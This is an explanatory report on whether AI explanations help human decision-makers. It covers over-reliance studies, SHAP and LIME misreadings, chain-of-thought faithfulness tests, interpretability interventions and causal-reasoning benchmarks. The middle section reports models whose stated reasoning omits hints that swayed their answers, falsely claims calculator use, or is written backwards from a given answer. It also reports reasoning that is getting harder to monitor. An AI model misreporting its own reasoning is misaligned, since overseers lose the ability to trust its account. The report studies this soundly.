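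*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) provides more direct evidence of over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it 92 per cent of the time if they saw feature-importance scores and 77 per cent if they saw no explanation. Each condition had only one wrong recommendation among five patients, so the result may depend heavily on which patients the researchers chose. Accuracy was higher with AI than without it, but it did not differ significantly between the versions with and without explanations, so the study does not show that explanations contributed to the enhancement in the title.

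### Results across many experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two co-authors published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

The results depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. Combining the two tended to improve on both when the people were more accurate, but when the AI was, people tended to make its results worse by overruling it. A board usually doesn't know whether it or the model is more accurate, because neither has made enough comparable decisions to judge by.

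Medical studies give similar results, though many of them are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time when working alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Because the three conditions followed one another, practice may also have contributed to the gains.

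In another of the eight studies, an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual explanations produced more understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or a heat-map method. However, the participants were not medical experts, and those three outcomes don't measure diagnostic accuracy.

More detailed explanations do not reliably help either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses. More explanation did not always improve trust or performance, though with so few clinicians the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

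Some favourable results depend on which advice researchers showed participants. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. In such a test, anything that persuades people to agree will improve accuracy, including an explanation that would persuade them just as well if the advice were wrong.

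Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately, since these could detect this problem. They found 22 published since 2018. Attempts to improve reliance, through explanations or other means, helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so there is little direct evidence about experienced decision-makers.

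### Higher stakes and less accurate explanations

People might check advice more carefully when a decision matters than when they stand to lose 50 cents. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with an invented disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks. The 52 people in the analysis diagnosed 40 X-rays, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in 12 cases. Some learned that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus, and others that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

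The high-stakes group spent longer on the AI's advice but followed wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate overall. Johnson suggests that pressure may have led people to defer to the AI, perhaps because they felt less responsible for the result.

The details support a more cautious reading. In the low-stakes group, the odds that people stuck to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time they took. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1), so it did not clearly make people defer more to the AI. Both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, so the higher stakes may not have registered strongly. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have helped.

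In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each chart was meant to show which part the AI had used. It overlapped with the part the AI really used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

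People predicted an AI's answers less accurately with explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. Their predictions were no worse at 55 per cent than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. A few predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it had used.

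People's ratings of their own understanding were correlated with their predictions only when the explanations were fully correct. A director who feels that a chart has made the model clear therefore has little reason to trust that feeling, because nobody on the board can see how faithful the chart is to the model.

Even a faithful explanation may not be enough. In the clinician trial, heat maps showed what the biased models were using, but clinicians mostly failed to act on that information.

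### Reading a score as advice

People can also understand what an explanation shows and then use it to answer a question it does not address. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in interviews and then in an experiment. Both used a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit.

In an interview study, nine people without training in machine learning could all read from a feature attribution which inputs had contributed most to an applicant's score. But four of them also thought the sign and size of a contribution showed how the score would respond if the input changed. One reasoned that since three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and the applicant should increase them. The attribution does not support this, because a contribution compares the applicant with a reference point and may not show which way the score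 would move after a small change.

Other explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven participants assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original score. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably help. One participant misread a chart and became more confident in the mistaken conclusion after another chart seemed to support it.

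Nine interviews can show how people reason but are too few to establish how common an error is. The experiment, with 316 people recruited online, gives better evidence of that. Each participant answered ten questions, six of which could not be answered from the explanation provided, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants given only a feature attribution and a short note about it recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. This figure combines results for several kinds of error, including treating one applicant's explanation as true of everyone.

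The researchers also tested a chatbot that checked whether the explanation on the screen could answer a participant's question. If not, the chatbot explained why, and the full version then showed a more suitable explanation. The participants later took the test without the chatbot.

| Group shown feature attributions | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
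| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Participants got better at both answerable and unanswerable questions, so they had not simply learned to say that they could not tell. But the chatbot users had more practice than the others. The test also followed immediately, so the improvement may not last. Even in the best group, participants failed to recognise about a third of the unanswerable questions.

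All these questions were about the model's score. Nobody had to take the further step of judging whether changing an input would make an applicant more likely to repay.

In experiments that Kevin Bauer and two co-authors published in 2023, laypeople played an investment game and property experts estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Some participants worked alone, some received AI predictions, and some also received explanations based on the inputs. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information and how they believed those things were related. People were more willing to learn from explanations that confirmed what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist or grow. The new beliefs also affected their decisions in related tasks.

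Learning from a model can be useful if the pattern it has found reflects a real cause. But if an investor concludes from a chart that balconies raise prices, when expensive districts just have more of them, the investor could keep that mistaken belief after they stop using the model.

Technical training may not prevent this confusion. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, including Bauer, observe that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating causes inside a model from causes in the world. They base this on their experience as researchers and practitioners, and did not measure how often data scientists make the mistake.

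### Presenting evidence for and against each option

If people accept an AI system's recommendations too readily or ignore the reasons for them, the system could show evidence for and against each option the decision-maker is considering, instead of recommending one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes this approach and calls it "evaluative AI".

Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer, which the usual explanation then justifies. Experts tend to think of a few plausible options and look for evidence that would support or rule out each one. His system would help them do this. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore their options. Deciding whether to enter a new market fits that description well.

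The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Miller cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and co-authors on ways to make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to decide before they see it. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who gives an answer and defends it over one who assesses their ideas. This preference is weak evidence, because the most popular kind of help in Buçinca's experiments was not the most effective.

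Withholding a model's recommendations could also make decisions worse if the model has proved more accurate than its users on similar cases. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose by about five points when they saw the AI's prediction, before they saw any explanation.

The proposal does not solve the causal problem either. A system might list high online orders as evidence for entering a country and strong local competitors as evidence against. If both entries come from the same confounded data, the board has two misleading associations instead of one. The format would help mainly if a director noticed that an argument depended on an untested causal claim and asked for evidence from elsewhere. A board can get some of this benefit without new software if each director writes down a decision, and what would change it, before seeing the model's forecast.

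### Conclusions that researchers draw from SHAP and LIME

Business researchers often use explanations in the way that Martens and colleagues warn about. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used one of these methods to explain a model, of which 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. The 150 papers included 109 from journals that the team classed as top journals.

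Typical claims were that an input has a positive effect on the outcome, or that one input matters more than another. One paper claimed that SHAP showed what actually drives hotel guests' satisfaction and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

Ragodos and colleagues counted any conclusion about how an input and the outcome are related in the data, which may describe only an association, so the 42 per cent is not an estimate of how many papers made causal claims. They did not establish that all these conclusions were false, but the methods did not justify them. In simulations, the scores often disagreed with the true relationships, even when every input was independent and the true model was a simple weighted sum.

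This seems to conflict with Cickovic and Serafino's test, in which rankings were almost perfect when inputs were independent. One likely reason is that they compared overall rankings of the inputs, whereas a SHAP score for a single case depends on how far that case is from the average. For example, if higher prices reduce sales, a product with a below-average price gets a positive score for price. A reader could easily think this means that higher prices increase sales.

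Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing each score by the input's distance from its average brings the scores closer to the true relationships. This prevents the sign from being misread in the price example, but it cannot remove confounding. In the earlier store-opening example, it would turn the score of +3 into an apparent effect of 1 per store, although the true effect was zero.

They conclude that researchers should use these explanations to propose hypotheses and then test them separately. The same advice suits a company, but their review suggests that editors and expert reviewers often let researchers skip the testing, and a board has less time and training than those editors and reviewers.

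### Surveys of officers and claims about corporate strategy

There is much less evidence about people who make strategic decisions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about military uses of AI. He found that officers supported adopting AI-enhanced technologies that they did not fully trust, which he calls a trust paradox. This is useful evidence about whether armed forces will accept such systems. But the officers were responding to descriptions of technologies, so their answers do not show whether they would notice a faulty recommendation or whether an explanation would help them notice it.

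The officers' answers are also consistent with Raees and Papangelis's distinction between trust and reliance. An officer who distrusts a system may still use it because a commander requires it or an enemy has a similar one. A finding that explanations increased officers' trust would therefore not show that their decisions had improved.

*The Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Enhancing Strategic Decision-Making* analyses 450 decisions at 15 multinational corporations. The preprint's abstract reports a 32 per cent improvement in "strategic alignment" when companies used insights from XAI and a 25 per cent reduction in operational risks.

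The abstract does not define strategic alignment or identify who judged it. Managers might have rated a decision as better aligned because they had a chart to justify it. The study also reports decision accuracy, which is difficult to measure when a company never observes the results of the options it rejected.

The abstract describes a regression and does not mention random assignment. Companies that adopt XAI may also have better data, more analysts or more careful managers, any of which could improve their decisions. Decisions at the same company share its managers and circumstances, so 450 decisions at 15 companies provide much less independent evidence than 450 separate cases would. The abstract also reports an R² of 0.78, which means that the regression accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in its outcome, but this measure of fit does not show whether XAI caused the improvement.

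A randomised experiment could test part of the claim without waiting years for results. Researchers could give managers a set of past market entries with the names removed and a model's forecast for each. A random half would also see explanations. Some forecasts would have planted faults, such as using order figures from after the stores opened. The researchers would count how often each group noticed a fault and how often it rejected a sound forecast. They could also ask managers what they expected to happen if the company increased the input with the highest score.

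## Language models' stated reasons and experiments on their internal workings

Managers increasingly get explanations in prose instead of charts. A director can ask a language model whether the company should enter a country and receive a recommendation with a page of reasons. The page is easier to read than a SHAP chart, but it is text the model generated, whereas a SHAP chart is calculated from a model's predictions.

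A SHAP score may not measure what a decision-maker needs to know, but it comes from a fixed formula, so another analyst with the same model, data and settings can repeat the calculation. A language model generates its stated reasons like any other text, and no formula connects them to whatever determined its answer. A memo it writes can therefore be convincing without describing how the model arrived at its recommendation.

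One possible advantage of written reasons is that they can help produce the answer if the model writes them first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model uses the words it has already written to generate the next ones, much as a person uses notes on paper to multiply two long numbers. But a model can also reach an answer some other way and write plausible reasoning to fit it, and the two kinds of text may look the same.

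Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasoning with its internal workings by tracing how its internal features influence one another. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model wrote that it had used a calculator on one hard maths problem, but the trace showed that it had guessed, incorrectly. When the researchers gave the model an expected solution to check, it wrote steps that justified a wrong answer, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the solution it was given. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that the model occasionally produces such arguments.

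### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Few people can trace a model's internals, but anyone can test its stated reasons by adding a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The result is a simple fraction:

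acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In 2023, Turpin and co-authors showed that cues in a prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers in its worked examples, could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues in 25 per cent of the cases where they changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

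Young tested 12 open-weight models using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate varied greatly with the kind of hint, but model size hardly predicted it. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
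| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The professor hint is the closest to what a company might put in a prompt, since an executive asking for advice may mention that the chairman or a well-known consultant already favours entry. Young's exam questions show that a model's reasoning may leave out this kind of influence, but not how often it would change a strategic recommendation.

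The rates depend on how researchers count. For the figures in the table, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a procedure that accepted any reasoning containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. With this procedure, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent rather than 69.7, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3 per cent rather than 53.9. The gap for the professor hint is probably so large because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then claim to reach the same answer independently.

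Differences in method also make it hard to tell whether models are improving. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but used more explicit hints, defined acknowledgement more broadly, and may have tested an updated version of the model.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If about as many of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation happened by chance, that would be 29 per cent of them, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5.

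Many reasoning models keep their chain of thought separate from their final answer. Young found, using a rough keyword count, that 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. A short answer has to omit something, but a director who reads only the answer may miss the sentence that explains it.

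Even a model's full chain of reasoning may come after its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment in which models settled on an answer early and then continued to write reasoning. Questioning the model is not a reliable check either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had influenced their answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

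A company can run the hint experiment on its own question, for example by submitting the same request 20 times with the sentence about the chairman and 20 times without it. If the model recommends entry 18 times with the sentence and 9 times without it, the sentence almost certainly affects the recommendation, even if none of the memos mentions it.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

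Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the sentence about the chairman leads a model to write at length about online orders and say little about competitors, and this one-sided text then leads it to recommend entry. The memo never mentions the chairman, but its arguments still contributed to the recommendation.

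Zaman and Srivastava looked for such cases by running the hint test on three small models. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the chains did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. A separate analysis found that part of a hint's effect could pass through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

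The researchers also generated many chains of thought for the same question to see whether at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 16 attempts produced at least one mention in nearly 90 per cent of cases for one model, but in fewer than 50 per cent for the other two. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in tags or visual markers.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it is

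1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each chain has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, and that chance is the same for every question, at least one of 16 chains will mention it about 89 per cent of the time. Someone who reads a single memo would usually see no mention of the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a model leaves a hint out of its stated reasoning, the rest of that reasoning is not thereby false. But the omission can harm a board as much as a false statement can, because directors who do not know that the chairman's opinion influenced the model may treat its recommendation as independent support for that opinion.

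### Changing a model's internal activity

Researchers can experiment on a model's internal activity instead of relying on its account of itself. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record some of these numbers, replace or remove them, let the model finish, and compare its output with that of an unaltered run.

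*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The experiment had four steps.

1. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a pattern of activations that tends to make the model produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts.
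2. They looked for these patterns while the model processed the sentence, and found the one for "spider" in the middle layers.
3. They measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present and exchanged the two strengths, leaving everything else as it was.
4. They let the model finish. Its most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

In the third step, suppose that "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 0.5 (both figures are invented). If h is the original list of activations and v is the pattern for a word, the new list is

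h′ = h − 4.5 · v(spider) + 4.5 · v(ant)

The two runs used the same model and sentence and differed only in this exchange, so no confounder can explain the different answers. The researchers performed on the model the kind of intervention that Pearl's do-operator describes and observed both outcomes.

The researchers tried the exchange on 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

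The researchers also considered whether the successful exchanges could have changed the number directly, without affecting any reasoning about animals. This could happen if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". To check, they compared these exchanges with exchanges of the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

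Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model is using it. In another experiment, Gurnee and co-authors gave the model passages in Spanish and found the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations whatever the task. When they replaced it with the pattern for "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so only the task of naming an author depended on the pattern.

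Most of these results come from Anthropic researchers studying their own company's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful but limited check.

Findings about one model may not hold for another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave models maths problems with a prompt that elicited step-by-step reasoning, then inserted features from those runs into runs with a plain prompt. This significantly raised the probability of the answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

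### When several mechanisms fit the same behaviour

An intervention can show that one part of a model affects its output, but researchers usually want to describe the whole mechanism, and many descriptions may pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

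They trained a very small network on a rule called XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The earlier stores that made a profit if they were large and suburban, or small and central, follow this rule if "large" and "central" are the inputs. A network could calculate it in at least two ways:

- check whether the store is large or central, then exclude stores that are both;
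- check separately for large suburban stores and small central ones, then accept either.

Both methods give the right answer for every store, but they use different intermediate steps. If a researcher wanted to change how the network treats large suburban stores, only the second description would identify a specific part to alter.

The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. The team also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

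Larger networks allowed more circuit interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identified a related problem with a common way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate steps. They change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both produce the same output. A program adjusts the mapping to make the outputs match as often as possible.

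The test is informative only if the mapping is restricted. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few technical assumptions, an arbitrarily flexible mapping can make any algorithm that solves a task fit any network that solves the same task. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. The mapping can then recover that information and perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

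Experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested whether an algorithm for this task described language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched the models' output after every intervention. As in the earlier tests on randomised networks, a method that finds the same mechanism in an untrained model cannot show that training produced it.

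#### How researchers reply

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The problem disappears if researchers allow only linear mappings, which add up activations with fixed weights. In the task with two people, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways.

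This objection applies less to the spider experiment. Gurnee and co-authors calculated their word patterns from general text before running the test and did not adjust them to turn 8 into 6. The patterns could still be incomplete, which might explain some of the failed exchanges, but a flexible mapping did not produce the successes.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model's behavior. Such an explanation is often good enough for an engineer who wants to stop a particular error. For someone who wants to understand the model, they suggest stricter standards, such as justifying every part an explanation leaves out and testing the explanation against several criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

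Large language models may also have fewer competing explanations than these tiny networks, because their parts have to serve many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

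The pragmatic reply has a weakness for strategic decisions. Researchers can test a network with two binary inputs on all four possible cases, so competing explanations that fit all four make the same predictions. But they can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree about a country, competitor or crisis that the tests left out.

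### A faithful account that rests on a false premise

Even if all these difficulties were solved and a board had a complete and faithful account of a model's reasoning, the reasoning itself could still be wrong. In the spider experiment, a faithful account after the exchange would be that activity representing an ant led the model to answer 6. Ants have six legs, but the animal that spins webs is a spider, which has eight.

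Now suppose a furniture retailer asks a language model whether to enter a country with one large local competitor. Entry would earn 40 million euros if the competitor kept its prices and lose 60 million if it cut them. The model's reasoning is that the competitor has too much debt to afford a price war, so the chance of a price cut is only 10 per cent. Its expected profit is

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 million euros

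and it recommends entry. In fact, the competitor refinanced its debt last month and has plenty of cash. Suppose the true chance of a price cut is 70 per cent. The expected result is then

0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 60 = −30 million euros

The account would pass every test of faithfulness. If an analyst told the model that the competitor had no debt, the model would estimate a higher chance of a price cut and, once that chance exceeded 40 per cent, recommend staying out. If researchers replaced the internal pattern for "indebted" with the one for "cash-rich", the recommendation would change in the same way. These experiments would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model's representation of the debt caused its recommendation, but they would not check the competitor's actual finances.

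The account would still be useful because the directors could use it to identify which fact to check. If a memo attributed the recommendation to online orders, they might check the order figures, which could be accurate, and miss the mistake about the debt.

Even with the correct debt figure, the model's reasoning would still depend on the causal claim that a company with heavy debts will not cut its prices. A competitor that is short of cash might instead cut them to raise money quickly. The directors can check the debt by reading the competitor's accounts or calling its lenders, but they cannot look up how the competitor will respond to a new rival.

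## Tests of language models on causal and strategic questions

A director who cannot check a model's causal claim directly can still consider how well language models answer causal questions in general. Researchers have tested this with puzzles whose answers follow from the rules of causal inference. They have also compared models with experts, entered them in forecasting tournaments and had them make decisions for imaginary countries.

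### What a causal-reasoning test asks

Suppose a test gives a model these facts about three variables, A, B and C, and adds that no hidden variable influences them:

- each variable is correlated with the other two;
- among cases with the same value of B, A and C are unrelated.

The correct answer to the question "Does it follow that A causes B?" is no, because three causal structures fit the facts. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both A and C. A causes B only in the first structure.

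If A and C were unrelated overall but related among cases with the same value of B, the only structure that would fit is one in which A and C both cause B, and the answer would be yes.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated more than 200,000 such items, called Corr2Cause, for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* The answer is no for about 85 per cent of the test items, so they scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of true yes answers that it finds. A model that always says no scores zero. Random guessing scored 20 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29.

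Models trained on similar items did far better, but they had mostly learned the wording. The best model's score fell from 95 to 55 when Jin and colleagues rephrased the questions. The score of a version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z.

By 2025, reasoning models could do well without special training. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a prompt that set out a standard method for such problems, and the model scored 66. When they split the method into four prompts, the model scored 84. They did not test reworded items. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had tested a similar approach in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. They found that the gains remained after rewording and renaming, but they used older and much weaker models.

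These prompts specified which method to use, so the scores do not show that a model would use it without that instruction when a director asks about online orders. The items also stipulate that there are no hidden variables, which a board can almost never rule out.

### Shortcuts in the best-known test

Zhijing Jin and co-authors released CLadder later in 2023. Each problem gives the causal structure and some probabilities in words, followed by a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three levels. Early models scored only slightly above chance. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 per cent when they reasoned before answering.

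Clarke and colleagues doubt that a high score on CLadder shows causal reasoning, because the program that generates its questions leaves patterns in them. For example, a model can answer many questions about the effect of an action by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on simple features of the text, such as its length, certain phrases and these probabilities. It scored 86.8 per cent without any representation of causes.

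The researchers also deleted the description of the causal structure and the background conditions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. With the probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, so Clarke and colleagues think newer models most likely learned these patterns in training. Their results for individual question types fit this explanation less well.

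| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Collider bias is the misleading correlation that appears between two causes of an effect when someone looks only at cases where the effect is the same. In CLadder, the correct answer to a question about collider bias depends only on whether the question contains a "not". This is the easiest pattern to learn, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got 30 per cent of these questions wrong. In the last row, the random forest did no better than a coin toss, so the patterns it found cannot explain why the language models got about 94 per cent right. The language models may have learned subtler patterns, or they may have worked out the answers.

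The deletion results are also ambiguous, because a model can often guess a missing causal structure from the names of the variables, and some of CLadder's structures determine the answer without any numbers. The results suggest that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they do not show that the models cannot reason causally.

Clarke and colleagues report that every leading model scored about 50 per cent, or chance, on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions, when the prompt asked for a one-word answer. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, tested two of the same open models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, under different conditions and got 58 and 68 per cent. The near-chance scores therefore depend partly on how researchers ask the questions.

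### Results on unfamiliar causal structures

A fairer test would use causal structures that no model has seen. Dai and colleagues generated new ones with three to ten variables and wrote 18 types of question about them, most of which require an exact probability instead of a yes or no. They also limited how many questions a model could answer by a simpler calculation than the one intended. Without this control, a model could answer 58 per cent of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals that way.

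GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, got 46 per cent of the questions right. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got 35 per cent right when the questions used mathematical symbols, but 20 per cent when the same kinds of problem were written as stories. This drop matters for strategy because a board's problems are not presented in symbols. Neither model was among the strongest available.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks closer to an analyst's job. Each task came with a story, a table of artificial data and the tools to analyse it. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly based on their soil's permeability, which also affects erosion but has not been measured. For some tasks, the data and the stated structure could not determine the causal effect, so the correct response was to decline to estimate it.

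On 34 tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96 per cent over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 81 per cent, and most other models scored between 66 and 79. Each task is worth about 3 points, so small differences mean little, but Astra's lead is too large to dismiss. Performance remained stable when Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names but kept the rest of the task, which suggests that the models were not just recognising familiar pairs of causes and effects.

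A model that declines to answer when it should would be useful to the retailer whose store openings may or may not create revenue. But the stories in CausalDS always accurately describe how the variables influence one another. If a story states that soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, a model can work out what follows. The retailer's analyst would have to discover that unmeasured demand affects both store openings and revenue, and a model can miss a confounder that nobody mentions.

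### Causal facts in text

A model's training text might describe the confounder. In 2023, Matej Zečević and co-authors called language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can generate the statement that altitude affects temperature because many texts contain it. In their view, the model has learned a correlation between words that happen to state a causal fact, and it cannot work out a causal relationship that its training texts do not describe.

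Emre Kıcıman and co-authors reported much more favourable results the same year. They gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which influenced the other. Their best method was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used numerical data. They also reported 92 per cent accuracy on counterfactual questions about everyday situations.

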